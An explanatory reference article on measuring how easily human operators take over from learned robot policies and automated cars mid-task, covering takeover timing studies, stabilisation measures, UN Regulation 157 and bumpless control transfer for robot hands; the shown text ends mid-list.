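# Measuring how easily a human operator can take over from a learned policy mid-task

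## What does it mean for a person to take over from a learned policy mid-task?

A takeover occurs when the person supervising an automated system takes control from it partway through a task. For example, a driver might take the wheel of an automated car as it nears roadworks, a technician might steer a robot arm away from a jammed bolt, or a programmer might stop a software agent and finish the job by hand. The need for takeovers predates machine learning. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that taking over control is a main task that automation leaves to its human supervisor. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) repeat the point for automated cars and add that people supervise badly because they cannot stay vigilant for long while a machine does the work.

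The policy also affects the result, because its last actions determine the state of the task when the person takes over. Ease of takeover is how well an operator can continue from the point where the policy stops, and how much effort that takes.

### The policy, the operator and the cup

A policy is the rule that chooses a system's next action from what the system observes. In recent robots, the policy is usually a neural network that engineers train on recordings of people doing the task by remote control. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one. It takes in recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions chosen all at once. Each chunk holds 16 actions, and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy computes a new chunk. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy that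 also takes a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray".

Suppose a policy of this sort moves a robot arm carrying a full cup across a kitchen. The operator, the person who supervises the policy and may take control from it, watches with a hand-held controller. Halfway across, the cup starts to tilt. The operator takes over, levels the cup, steers the arm past the awkward spot and returns control to the policy, which is the hand-back. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar setup, in which a policy scooped rice from one bowl into another while an operator stood by with a virtual-reality controller. Pressing the trigger overrode the policy immediately, and releasing it gave control back.

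### From noticing to hand-back

The operator first has to notice the tilt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three conditions, each of which can fail. The relevant information must reach the supervisor, who must then detect it and interpret it correctly. If the camera is badly placed, the first condition fails because the surface of the liquid never appears on the screen.

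Understanding the problem takes more than noticing that the cup is tilting. The operator also has to know why it is tilting and what the arm would do next. If the policy is already turning the wrist to level the cup, an operator who adds a turn of the same size will tip it the other way. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives a similar example from automatic parking. A driver who sees the car rolling towards the soil around a tree should know whether the sensors miss that area or the software misreads their data.

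Control then passes to the operator, and this step can itself cause damage. If a robot hand copies the pose of the operator's hand, and the operator's hand is relaxed, the robot's fingers open and the cup falls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Engineers have several ways to avoid it. In the bolting robot of Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, the interface helps the operator engage the arm when the angle of the hand-held stylus matches that of the tool. On one robot in *I3L* (2026), the commands shift gradually from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds, but the operator lacks full control during that time, even if the cup is already tipping.

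The operator then makes the first deliberate input. In driving research, takeover time ends at this input, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) measures it from the takeover request.

A quick first input does not guarantee recovery. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing further to avoid a collision. Recovery therefore needs its own measures, such as stabilisation time, the time after takeover until the operator's control is as steady as in ordinary manual operation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in their robot-learning survey *Physical AI*, distinguish three outcomes that could all be called "recovered": the immediate hazard is gone (the cup stands level on the counter), the goal is achievable again (the gripper holds the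 cup firmly and the way is clear), or the task has resumed. They also warn that stopping is not always safe, since a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

Handing control back to the policy can cause new errors, because the policy planned its last action chunk before the operator moved the cup. One of the robots in *I3L* discards pending plans both at takeover and at release, and holds still until a new plan arrives. If a system uses the same alarm threshold to take control from the policy and to return it, a small rise in the alarm score just after the hand-back immediately returns control to the operator. *AutoIntervene* (2026) avoids this by using separate criteria for the two switches.

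### Who starts the takeover, and how much control passes

In Moletta and colleagues' system, the operator decides when to take over, while other systems request the takeover themselves. Robotics researchers call these human-gated and robot-gated systems, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines them by the information used to decide when to switch control. In a human-gated system, the person can compare the robot's proposed action with the one they would take. A robot-gated system has only the situation and its own proposed action, so its designers rely on substitutes for human judgement. Gao and colleagues describe one such method, ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when several copies of the policy disagree with one another or when a learned estimate puts the risk of task failure too high. It returns control to the policy once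 the policy's action agrees with the human's and the risk has fallen below a second threshold.

Whether the operator or the system starts the takeover affects the measurement. Lu and colleagues observe that a driver who starts a takeover is usually ready for it, whereas a driver may be unprepared when the car requests one. The unprepared driver has only the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment the system stops controlling the car. Operator-started takeovers should look better for this reason alone. They should also look better because they occur only when the operator has noticed something, so failures that nobody noticed are not counted.

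Control need not pass entirely. Smith and colleagues write the executed action as a weighted mix of two commands:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{operator}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The policy acts alone at α = 1, and the operator acts alone at α = 0. A full takeover switches α from 1 to 0. At values in between, the operator makes a partial correction, an input that changes part of what the policy does while the policy keeps running. Suppose the policy moves the cup forward at 4 centimetres per second and the operator pushes left at the same speed. At α = 0.5, the cup moves forward at 2 centimetres per second and left at 2 centimetres per second. An operator can also make a partial correction without blending. In Herrmann's parking example, the driver can change a single setting, such as how far from the tree the car should turn, while the machine does all the steering.

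### Frequency, permission and quality

People often confuse three properties of a system with a human supervisor. The intervention rate is the share of time steps or episodes in which a human was in control. Interruptibility is whether an agent stops or changes course when told to, without learning to avoid being stopped. Ease of takeover concerns what happens once the person has control. Some authors call it intervenability, though Herrmann uses that word more broadly, for an interface through which people can observe an automated process, change it temporarily and let it resume.

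A system can be fully interruptible and still leave the operator unable to rescue the task. *RoboPSer* (2026) describes a robot hand that spins pens, a task that leaves little time to think. Two operators, each with at most 30 minutes of practice, tried to rescue six kinds of failure by taking over all or part of the hand. The hand yielded control every time, but neither operator rescued any of the failures. Corrections that an optimisation procedure had worked out beforehand rescued the same cases 64.2% of the time on average for one operator and 55.8% for the other, so recovery was possible. Results from two people with half an hour of training cannot settle what an expert might manage.

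The intervention rate is just as poor a guide to quality. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three rules for combining a person's gamepad commands with those of one fixed VLA policy. On a real arm, people were in control 43% to 45% of the time under every rule, while success ranged from 64.3% to 77.4%. The study compared each rule with pure remote control but not with the other rules, so the ranking among them is uncertain, but success rates differed even though intervention rates were nearly identical. A low rate may also mean that the policy is capable, that the operator misses its failures, or that the operator has learned that stepping in makes things worse.

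### State gap and entry cost

We still need a measurable definition of ease of takeover. The definitions below, including the terms "state gap" and "entry cost", are this reference's own.

Take a state *s* in the middle of the task, such as the cup at a certain tilt, halfway across the kitchen. Call an operator warm who has been in control up to this state, and cold who enters it from supervision or from another activity. Let $J_{\text{policy}}$, $J_{\text{warm}}$ and $J_{\text{cold}}$ be the expected outcomes if the policy, a warm operator or a cold operator continues from *s*. The outcome can be any score for which higher is better; a success rate is the simplest. The gain from a takeover is then

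$$J_{\text{cold}} - J_{\text{policy}} = (J_{\text{warm}} - J_{\text{policy}}) - (J_{\text{warm}} - J_{\text{cold}})$$

The first bracket is the state gap, which is how much better or worse a warm operator would do than the policy from the same state. The second is the entry penalty, which is how much worse a cold operator does than a warm one.

Suppose the policy would deliver the cup without a spill in 50% of attempts from this state, a warm operator in 80% and a cold operator in 65%. The state gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the entry loss is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. The takeover therefore gains 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, half of what a warm operator would have gained.

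The gain alone is a poor measure of how easy the takeover was, because it also depends on how good the policy is. If engineers improve the policy so that it succeeds in 70% of attempts from the same state, the gain drops to −0.05 and the takeover does harm, even though the operator performs exactly as before. If the policy succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the gain rises to 0.55. Entry cost alone can also be misleading. If the policy stops with the cup tipped so far that a warm operator would save it 20% of the time and a cold one 18%, the entry cost is only 0.02, but the takeover is not easy. A useful report therefore gives all three outcomes.

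There is some evidence that people drive less steadily just after taking over from automation. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* compared how drivers overtook a slower car in ordinary manual driving and after resuming control from automation. Average speed did not differ significantly, but speed fluctuated significantly more after automation, and 12 repetitions did not reduce the effect. Speed fluctuation measures steadiness, not whether the manoeuvre succeeded, so the result shows that drivers behave differently after taking over but not what consequences the difference has.

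The warm operator is the hard part of any such experiment, because people seldom steer a robot into the odd states that a struggling policy reaches and may never arrive at *s* unaided. Li and colleagues came close to solving this in part of their study by starting operators already in control, which kept the disruption of the transfer out of the results. A simulator that can restore a saved state would allow the same for more complicated situations, provided the operator has time to settle in before measurement begins.

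Experimenters must also state whether the operator may hand control back. In the real-arm trials of Zhou and colleagues, the policy alone succeeded 8.3% of the time, and people who did the whole task by remote control succeeded 34.5% of the time. People who could take over and hand back control as they liked succeeded 77.4% of the time. These operators would have looked far less useful if they had not been allowed to return control.

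All of these quantities depend on the interface and the operator as well as the policy. Zhou and colleagues tested three ways of sharing control in simulated tasks, with one policy and one group of 14 people. Success was 44.0% with an even blend of the person's and the policy's commands, 65.5% with full takeover, and 75.0% with a blend that gave the policy more weight when its direction agreed with the person's. Li and colleagues had two people pick up and place small parts with a robot hand. Their average times were 43.9 and 61.9 seconds under ordinary remote control, and a better interface cut the gap between them from 18.0 seconds to 5.6. These figures are rough because they come from two operators with five trials each, but the original gap between the operators was larger than the 10.1 seconds that the new interface saved on average. A fair comparison of two policies therefore has to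 use the same interface and operators, or a difference in operator skill may be mistaken for a difference between the policies.

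## How long do drivers need to regain control of an automated car, and how well do they then drive?

Researchers have measured takeovers in cars far more often than in robots or software agents. Most of this work concerns conditional automation (Level 3). A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. In a Level 3 car, the driver must take over when the car issues a takeover request but may read or watch a film until then, and so is usually a cold operator.

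On average, drivers make their first deliberate input two to three seconds after the takeover request. They take longer to drive steadily again, with estimates ranging from about 8 to 40 seconds depending on what researchers measure and how they decide that the measure has stabilized.

### How researchers stage a takeover

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all took place in driving simulators, and five used a real car. In the simulator, the participant sits in front of screens, sometimes inside a real car body, and reads, plays a game or answers questions while the simulated car drives itself. Then the car sounds an alarm because it cannot handle something ahead, such as a crash that blocks the lane, and the participant has a few seconds to steer or brake.

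*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes two experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers, who played a number puzzle on a phone while the car drove 13 kilometres through a city. The car requested four takeovers on each trip, one before a school area. For each request, it beeped and showed a countdown on the windscreen display, and the automation ended five seconds after the beep.

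Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency without endangering anyone, but they also change how people behave. Zhang and colleagues note that participants who feel little risk may respond more slowly than they would on the road. Practice, however, made drivers respond about one second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. Repeated alarms lead participants to expect another, while the owner of an automated car may go weeks without one.

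### What counts as taking over

In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and divided a takeover into three stages. In the orientation stage, the driver notices the request to take over and looks up from the other task. In the initialisation stage, the driver begins the action they have decided on. In the action execution stage, the driver carries out the manoeuvre, such as a lane change.

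Researchers measure response time to different points in this sequence. Six papers timed the driver's first look at the road, and 14 timed the return of the hands to the wheel or the foot to the pedal. Another 30 timed the moment the driver switched the automation off, while 25 timed the start of the first manoeuvre, which is the usual definition of takeover time. Three timed the end of the lane change. The terms are also inconsistent, as some papers use "reaction time" for the return of the hands and others for the start of the manoeuvre.

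Even researchers who time the first manoeuvre disagree about how far the wheel or pedal has to move before it counts. The most common thresholds are 2° of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. In the papers Cao and colleagues list, the steering threshold ranges from 0.25° to 10° and the brake threshold from 0.036% to 10%. A low threshold may count an accidental bump of the wheel, while a high one makes the measured time too long because the driver was already steering before reaching it.

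Suppose a driver starts to turn the wheel two seconds after the request, at a steady 10° per second. The wheel passes 0.25° at 2.03 seconds, 2° at 2.2 seconds and 10° at 3 seconds, so the measured takeover time varies by almost a second depending on which angle is used as the threshold. If steering is the only measure, a driver who needs only a slight correction may never reach a 10° threshold and so never count as having taken over.

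An international standard ends takeover time at the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when that is. Some say it begins when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others with the first conscious input. Liang and colleagues prefer the first conscious input, partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. Timing only until the hands return would miss most of the differences in how long drivers take to decide.

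### How quickly drivers respond

The 129 experiments supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from differences in the situations participants faced. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which participants had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, participants had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average.

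To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which comes closest to showing cause and effect. They also looked for correlations across all the experiments and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information.

The time budget had one of the largest effects. Within experiments, a longer budget raised the average takeover time by 1.35 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over.

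Takeover time therefore depends on drivers' choices as well as their abilities. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may be more cautious, and so take over promptly even when they could wait.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to regain control. A visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds, so having something in the hands seems to matter more than looking away from the road. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster when the takeover request included a sound or a vibration than when it was purely visual. Drivers who had closed their eyes beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task. These last two comparisons each rest on five or fewer studies.

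In the statistical model, each circumstance multiplies the takeover time by a fixed factor:

$$T = T_0 \times e^{b_1 x_1} \times e^{b_2 x_2} \times \dots$$

Here $T_0$ is the takeover time in a baseline situation, each $x$ is 1 if a circumstance applies and 0 if it does not, and each $b$ is the size of its effect. The baseline is 2.15 seconds, for a driver who is doing a visual task with nothing in the hands, gets an urgent, audible request, and has no other traffic to consider. A handheld device multiplies this time by $e^{0.231}$, or 1.26, raising it to 2.71 seconds. Low urgency multiplies the baseline by 1.59, raising it to 3.43 seconds. If both apply and neither effect changes the other, the model predicts 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59, or about 4.3 seconds.

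Takeovers on real roads look faster. Favarò and colleagues collected data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues report that the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and they calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That figure must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases, because a simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds. The slowest manufacturer can have supplied at most about 14% of the cases. The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds does not measure how much simulators slow people down, because the drivers, cars and situations also differed.

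Some drivers take far longer to regain control when nothing is urgent. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment in which Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour. When the car asked them to take over on a motorway with no hazard ahead, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

### Why the average is a poor design figure

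Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take very long, which pulls the average takeover time above the median, the time by which half of the drivers have responded. Zhang and colleagues found that the average was typically 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both figures.

That ratio gives a rough idea of how long the tail is. Assume that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for response times, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The median is then 2.72 / 1.123 = 2.42 seconds. In a log-normal distribution the average divided by the median equals $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the logarithms, so $\sigma$ is about 0.48. One driver in twenty would then need more than

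$$2.42 \times e^{1.645 \times 0.48} \approx 5.3 \text{ seconds}$$

and one in a hundred would need more than about 7.4 seconds. A car that allowed exactly the average time would stop driving before about 40% of drivers had made an input.

These numbers illustrate the shape of the distribution and should not guide the design of a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show which time budget is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The average also leaves out some of the worst cases, because participants who never responded had no takeover time.

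Across the experiments, takeover times also varied more when the average was longer (the mean and standard deviation correlated at r = 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver usually slows the slowest drivers even more. A designer who expects drivers to need one more second on average should therefore give them more than one extra second to take over.

### How well people drive after taking over

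Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after taking over. These are four of the measures that Cao and colleagues found, with the number of papers that used each.

| Measure | What researchers calculate | Papers (of 71) | Main weakness |
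|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time that remained before a crash if both vehicles had kept their speed | 17 | Hard braking can improve it |
| Lane-position variability | The standard deviation of the car's distance from the centre of the lane | 19 | A deliberate lane change raises it |
| Steering reversals | How often the wheel turns one way and then back by at least a set angle | 8 | The count depends on the chosen angle and time window |
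| Collisions | The number of crashes | 7 | A near miss counts as a success |

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead. The time to collision is 50 / 20 = 2.5 seconds. If the driver brakes hard, the time to collision may never fall much lower, so the takeover looks safe. A driver who waits a moment, checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly may get a worse score because the minimum time to collision is shorter. Liang and colleagues cite the same objection to this measure from Radlmayr and colleagues, who found that a long minimum time to collision often comes with abrupt braking. Sudden braking can also endanger the cars behind.

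Lane-position variability is a suitable measure when the driver only has to stay in lane. A value of 0.2 metres means the car typically strays about that far from its average position. Many steering reversals suggest that the driver is correcting repeatedly, which researchers associate with distraction.

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and found no agreed standard. They warn that studies of the same question can reach opposite conclusions because they measure different things. Few of the indicators measure the driver's comfort or effort, although a driver who finds every takeover frightening may stop using the automation.

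Most of these scores describe only drivers who have just taken over, so they cannot show how much taking over affects driving. Cao and colleagues mention one exception, in which Kamezaki and colleagues measured how unpredictable the steering was in ordinary manual driving and after a takeover. They concluded that taking over caused a surge in the driver's workload.

### When the driving becomes steady

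Drivers take several times longer to stabilise their control of the car than to make their first input. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off after every six minutes of driving in one condition, and when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds in another. The researchers measured lane-position variability and quick steering corrections in each five-second slice of the first minute of manual driving.

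Both measures were low for the first ten seconds, then rose sharply, and levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers took around ten seconds to resume control and then overcorrected. A researcher who looked only for low variability would therefore have judged these drivers steady before they had really begun to drive.

Drivers made more steering corrections and kept their eyes on the road ahead more consistently after the predictable switch-offs than after those that followed inattention. In the latter case, their gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds. The two conditions differed in both predictability and the driver's attention at takeover, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

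Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, argued that the earlier study had found its plateau by eye, and proposed a way to calculate it. They divide the minute after takeover into one-second steps. For each candidate second, they keep the earlier steps as separate points, average everything from that second onwards into one final point, and fit a straight line through the result. A line fits well while the driver is still settling, because the measure changes steadily, but adding more seconds after the measure levels off makes the fit worse. They take the second with the best fit as the stabilisation time.

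They applied this method to 38 drivers who had been repeating numbers from a screen while the car drove. In the easiest version of the task, the drivers said the current number, and in the hardest they said the one shown two numbers earlier. On the motorway, average lane position settled after 13 seconds for the easiest version, 17 for the middle one and 22 for the hardest. Mental load before the takeover therefore seems to delay recovery.

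The 22-second figure describes only one measure. Lane-position variability settled in under 5 seconds after the two easier tasks and in 10 seconds after the hardest. Speed and the distance to the car ahead had not settled by the end of the minute. The researchers excluded the first ten seconds when calculating average lane position, to leave out the corrections drivers make as they grip the wheel, so they could not have detected it settling earlier. Drivers also had a ten-second countdown to prepare before they received control.

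*Post-Takeover Proficiency* found shorter times with a different test. It analysed 704 takeovers in short windows that began every two seconds, and counted a measure as stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one. Steering stabilised after eight seconds and speed after eight to ten, but skin conductance, a sign of stress, did not stabilise in that time. The last window began 12 seconds after the takeover, so the study could not have found a stabilisation time of 35 seconds.

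Drivers' own judgements fall between these results. In three experiments by Kim and colleagues, summarised in the same article, drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. The article also cites a study in which, for more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

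Merat, Melnicuk and the 704-takeover study all measure when driving stops changing, but it may not be as good as ordinary manual driving at that point. In Melnicuk and colleagues' experiment, lane-position variability levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3 metres they give as typical of normal driving. Either the drivers settled into worse driving than normal, or the simulator made everyone less precise. Recording each driver in uninterrupted manual control on the same stretch of road would show which explanation is right.

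### How much warning is enough

Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, propose that a longer warning helps drivers respond and settle, but only up to a point. When the warning time, or time budget, is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver overreacts or crashes. As the budget grows, the result improves until the driver has enough time to understand the situation and act smoothly. Beyond that point, extra time adds little safety, and the driver may find the wait annoying or take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. A graph of outcome against time budget would look like an upside-down U, with a steep rise and a gentle decline.

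To find a good budget, Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a takeover buffer, which is spare time for completing the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, so most of the budget comes after the driver's first input. A separate experiment tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set.

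The right time budget also depends on speed. One study in the review found that seven seconds, the most common budget in experiments with distracted drivers, was too long at 80 kilometres per hour but suitable between 100 and 130. A fixed budget would therefore be wrong in some situations even if every driver were the same.

The average buffer of six seconds is less informative than it looks, because recommended budgets partly reflect what researchers chose to test. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies with recommended budgets, and in eight of them the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. If an experiment compares only four and seven seconds and finds seven better, it can't show whether ten or fifteen would be better still.

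Evidence for the decline at long budgets is also thin. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, since longer ones added little safety. But the older people Yin and Pan asked preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues combine safety and comfort into a single outcome, and they expect the decline to come mainly from comfort and efficiency. A study that counted only collisions might find a curve that rises and then stays flat. The review presents its curve as a proposal and calls for experiments to measure it.

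Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, which complicates the formula. In Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review, increasing the time budget from three seconds to seven raised the average takeover time from 1.14 to 3.04 seconds. The time left after the first input therefore grew from 1.86 to 3.96 seconds, so only about half of the extra four seconds remained for the manoeuvre. A car that calculates its budget from a predicted takeover time has to account for the budget's effect on that time.

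The stabilisation results suggest that the time budgets in many experiments are too short. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* argues that the budget should cover both the reaction and the stabilisation. Allowing two or three seconds for the first input and eight to ten seconds for steering and speed to settle gives a total of 10 to 13 seconds. The average budget in the studies the paper reviewed was only six seconds.

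### What UN rules require

The rules for cars on the road give drivers more time than most experiments do. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. The car must request a takeover early enough for a safe transition, and it must keep driving while it waits for the driver. The regulation does not set a single time budget for every situation.

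If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may not begin this manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the request, unless the vehicle or the automation has failed severely, in which case it may begin immediately. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds of the request.

When an event is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. A car that kept its speed until it began braking would therefore have to make the request at least half a kilometre before the exit.

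The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unexpected event. An obstacle may be much less than ten seconds away, and if a collision is imminent, the regulation relies on the car to brake or swerve. Many simulator experiments instead switch the automation off after five or seven seconds and leave the driver to avoid the crash. They therefore test drivers in a harsher situation than a car that follows this regulation should normally create.

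The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements within the last 30 seconds. When the car requests a takeover, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. This rule does not cover handheld phones, although handheld devices produced one of the largest delays in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

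These provisions come from the version that took effect in January 2023. In May 2026, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency still named Regulation 157 as the approval standard for such cars in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Council of the EU had listed Regulation 157 among the regulations the forum might amend at that session, so it is worth checking the latest amendments before relying on the ten-second rule.

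### The car's own driving rarely varies

Driving researchers have rarely varied how the car drives before the takeover. They have mostly varied the driver's age, the driver's handheld task, the sound of the alarm, the traffic and the time budget. Of the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues examined, only the level of automation describes the driving system itself, and it mostly separates drivers who have to watch the road from those who don't.

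The cars in these experiments also tend to drive simply. Merat and colleagues used two controllers, one that held the car at 70 miles per hour or 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and one that kept it in the middle of the lane. So their drivers took over a car that was already well placed and moving predictably. A learned policy may stop controlling the car halfway through a lane change or while braking for something the driver has not seen.

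The driving studies therefore show a good deal about how taking over affects a driver's performance, though few compare these drivers with people who were already driving. They show little about which policies are easier to take over from. Researchers could test this by having two policies drive the same route and issue the same takeover request at the same place, with the same time budget. One policy might slow down and leave a larger gap as it approached the roadworks, while the other kept its speed until the request. If drivers recovered better after one policy than the other, the difference would come from the policy's driving.

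## Does the robot jolt when control changes hands?

In most cars, the steering wheel turns as the automation steers, so it is already at the right angle when the driver takes hold of it. A robot operator's controls often don't follow the robot this way, which causes the gesture jump described earlier. Suppose a robot's finger is bent 60° around the cup, while the operator's finger is bent only 10° inside a motion-tracking glove. If the software switches straight to the glove's reading, the robot's finger opens by 50°.

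Engineers can remove nearly all of the jolt, and one experiment cut its average size by 99.8%. A smooth transfer protects the robot's grasp at the moment of the switch, but it does not guarantee that the robot will be easy to control afterwards, and it cannot improve the situation the operator takes over.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers face the same problem when a person and an automatic controller take turns running a machine, and they call the solution bumpless transfer. Herbst (2019) writes in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* that the control signal should not jump when someone switches from manual to automatic control, changes to a different controller or adjusts a controller that is running.

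The course notes *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* simulate a small heater. A person sets it to 50% power, waits for the temperature to approach 50°C, and turns on a controller with a target of 50°C. The controller adds three terms. *P* depends on the current temperature, *I* accumulates past errors, and *D* responds to how fast the temperature is changing.

Suppose the temperature is steady at exactly 50°C. With the settings in the notes, *P* is −100 and *D* is close to zero. *I* is also zero because the controller was off and accumulated nothing. The controller's output is therefore about −100% power, and the heater shuts off even though the temperature was right.

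The remedy is to keep the controller running in the background during manual operation. The software continually adjusts *I* so that the controller's output matches the power the person has chosen:

$$I = 50 - P - D = 50 - (-100) - 0 = 150$$

When the person switches to automatic control, the controller asks for −100 + 150 = 50% power, so nothing jumps.

In a takeover, control passes from the policy to the operator. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer, reports on the industrial automation blog ISA Interchange that nearly everyone in his company's plants uses "bumpless" to mean that the output stays the same when automatic control ends. This is easy to arrange if the manual control is a number on a screen, because the software can fill in the last automatic value. Software cannot reset an operator's hand this way, but it can either move the control device to match the robot or change how it interprets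 the hand's movements.

### How relative mapping removes the jump

Relative mapping changes the interpretation. At the moment of takeover, $t_0$, the software records the pose of the robot's hand and the pose of the operator's hand. From then on, it adds the operator's movement since takeover to the robot's recorded pose. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, used this method on a 16-joint robot hand:

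$$q_{\text{command}}(t) = q_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \big(q_{\text{operator}}(t) - q_{\text{operator}}(t_0)\big)$$

Here $q_{\text{operator}}$ is the operator's hand pose after the software converts it into robot joint angles. For the finger around the cup, the first command is 60° + (10° − 10°) = 60°, so the robot's finger stays where it is. If the operator then bends their finger from 10° to 15°, the robot's finger bends to 65°.

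However, the 50° difference between the two fingers remains. The operator can straighten their finger by only another 10°, so the robot's finger cannot open past 50°. To let go of the cup, the operator has to disengage, bend their own finger and take over again.

The starting value also matters. Yin and colleagues start from the robot's actual pose, whereas *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from the last command. These can differ when a robot holds something. The fingers may be commanded to close further than the cup allows, and that difference between command and pose keeps the grip firm. Starting from the actual pose could therefore loosen the grip slightly, even though the fingers do not visibly jump.

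### Measuring the jump

Li and colleagues define the jump as the size of the change in the hand's joint commands between the control step just before takeover and the one just after:

$$\text{jump} = \lVert q(t_0^+) - q(t_0^-) \rVert_2$$

The double bars mean the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one joint command changes by 0.03, another by 0.04 and the rest stay the same, the jump is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

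The jolt at takeover was measured on a platform with 56 joints, in two seven-joint arms and two 21-joint hands. Operators wore gloves that tracked their fingers and pressed a foot pedal to take over. In the Drill task, the robot held an electric drill in a closed grip. In the Bread Clip task, its hand was more open. In each trial, the operator established a stable grasp by remote control, then let the policy run and took over three times. Ten such trials gave 30 takeovers for each method on each task.

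The researchers compared four ways to transfer control:

- Direct switching makes the robot's hand copy the operator's hand pose at once.
- Joint-change mapping is the relative mapping in the formula above.
- Jacobian mapping tracks how far the operator's fingertips move and converts this into joint movements, using a matrix (the Jacobian) that relates small joint movements to small fingertip movements.
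- Optimised mapping, the researchers' own method, searches at every step for a robot pose whose fingertips have moved as the operator's have since takeover. It penalises sudden movements and collisions between fingers. As the operator's thumb and finger come together, it gives more weight to closing the robot's pinch.

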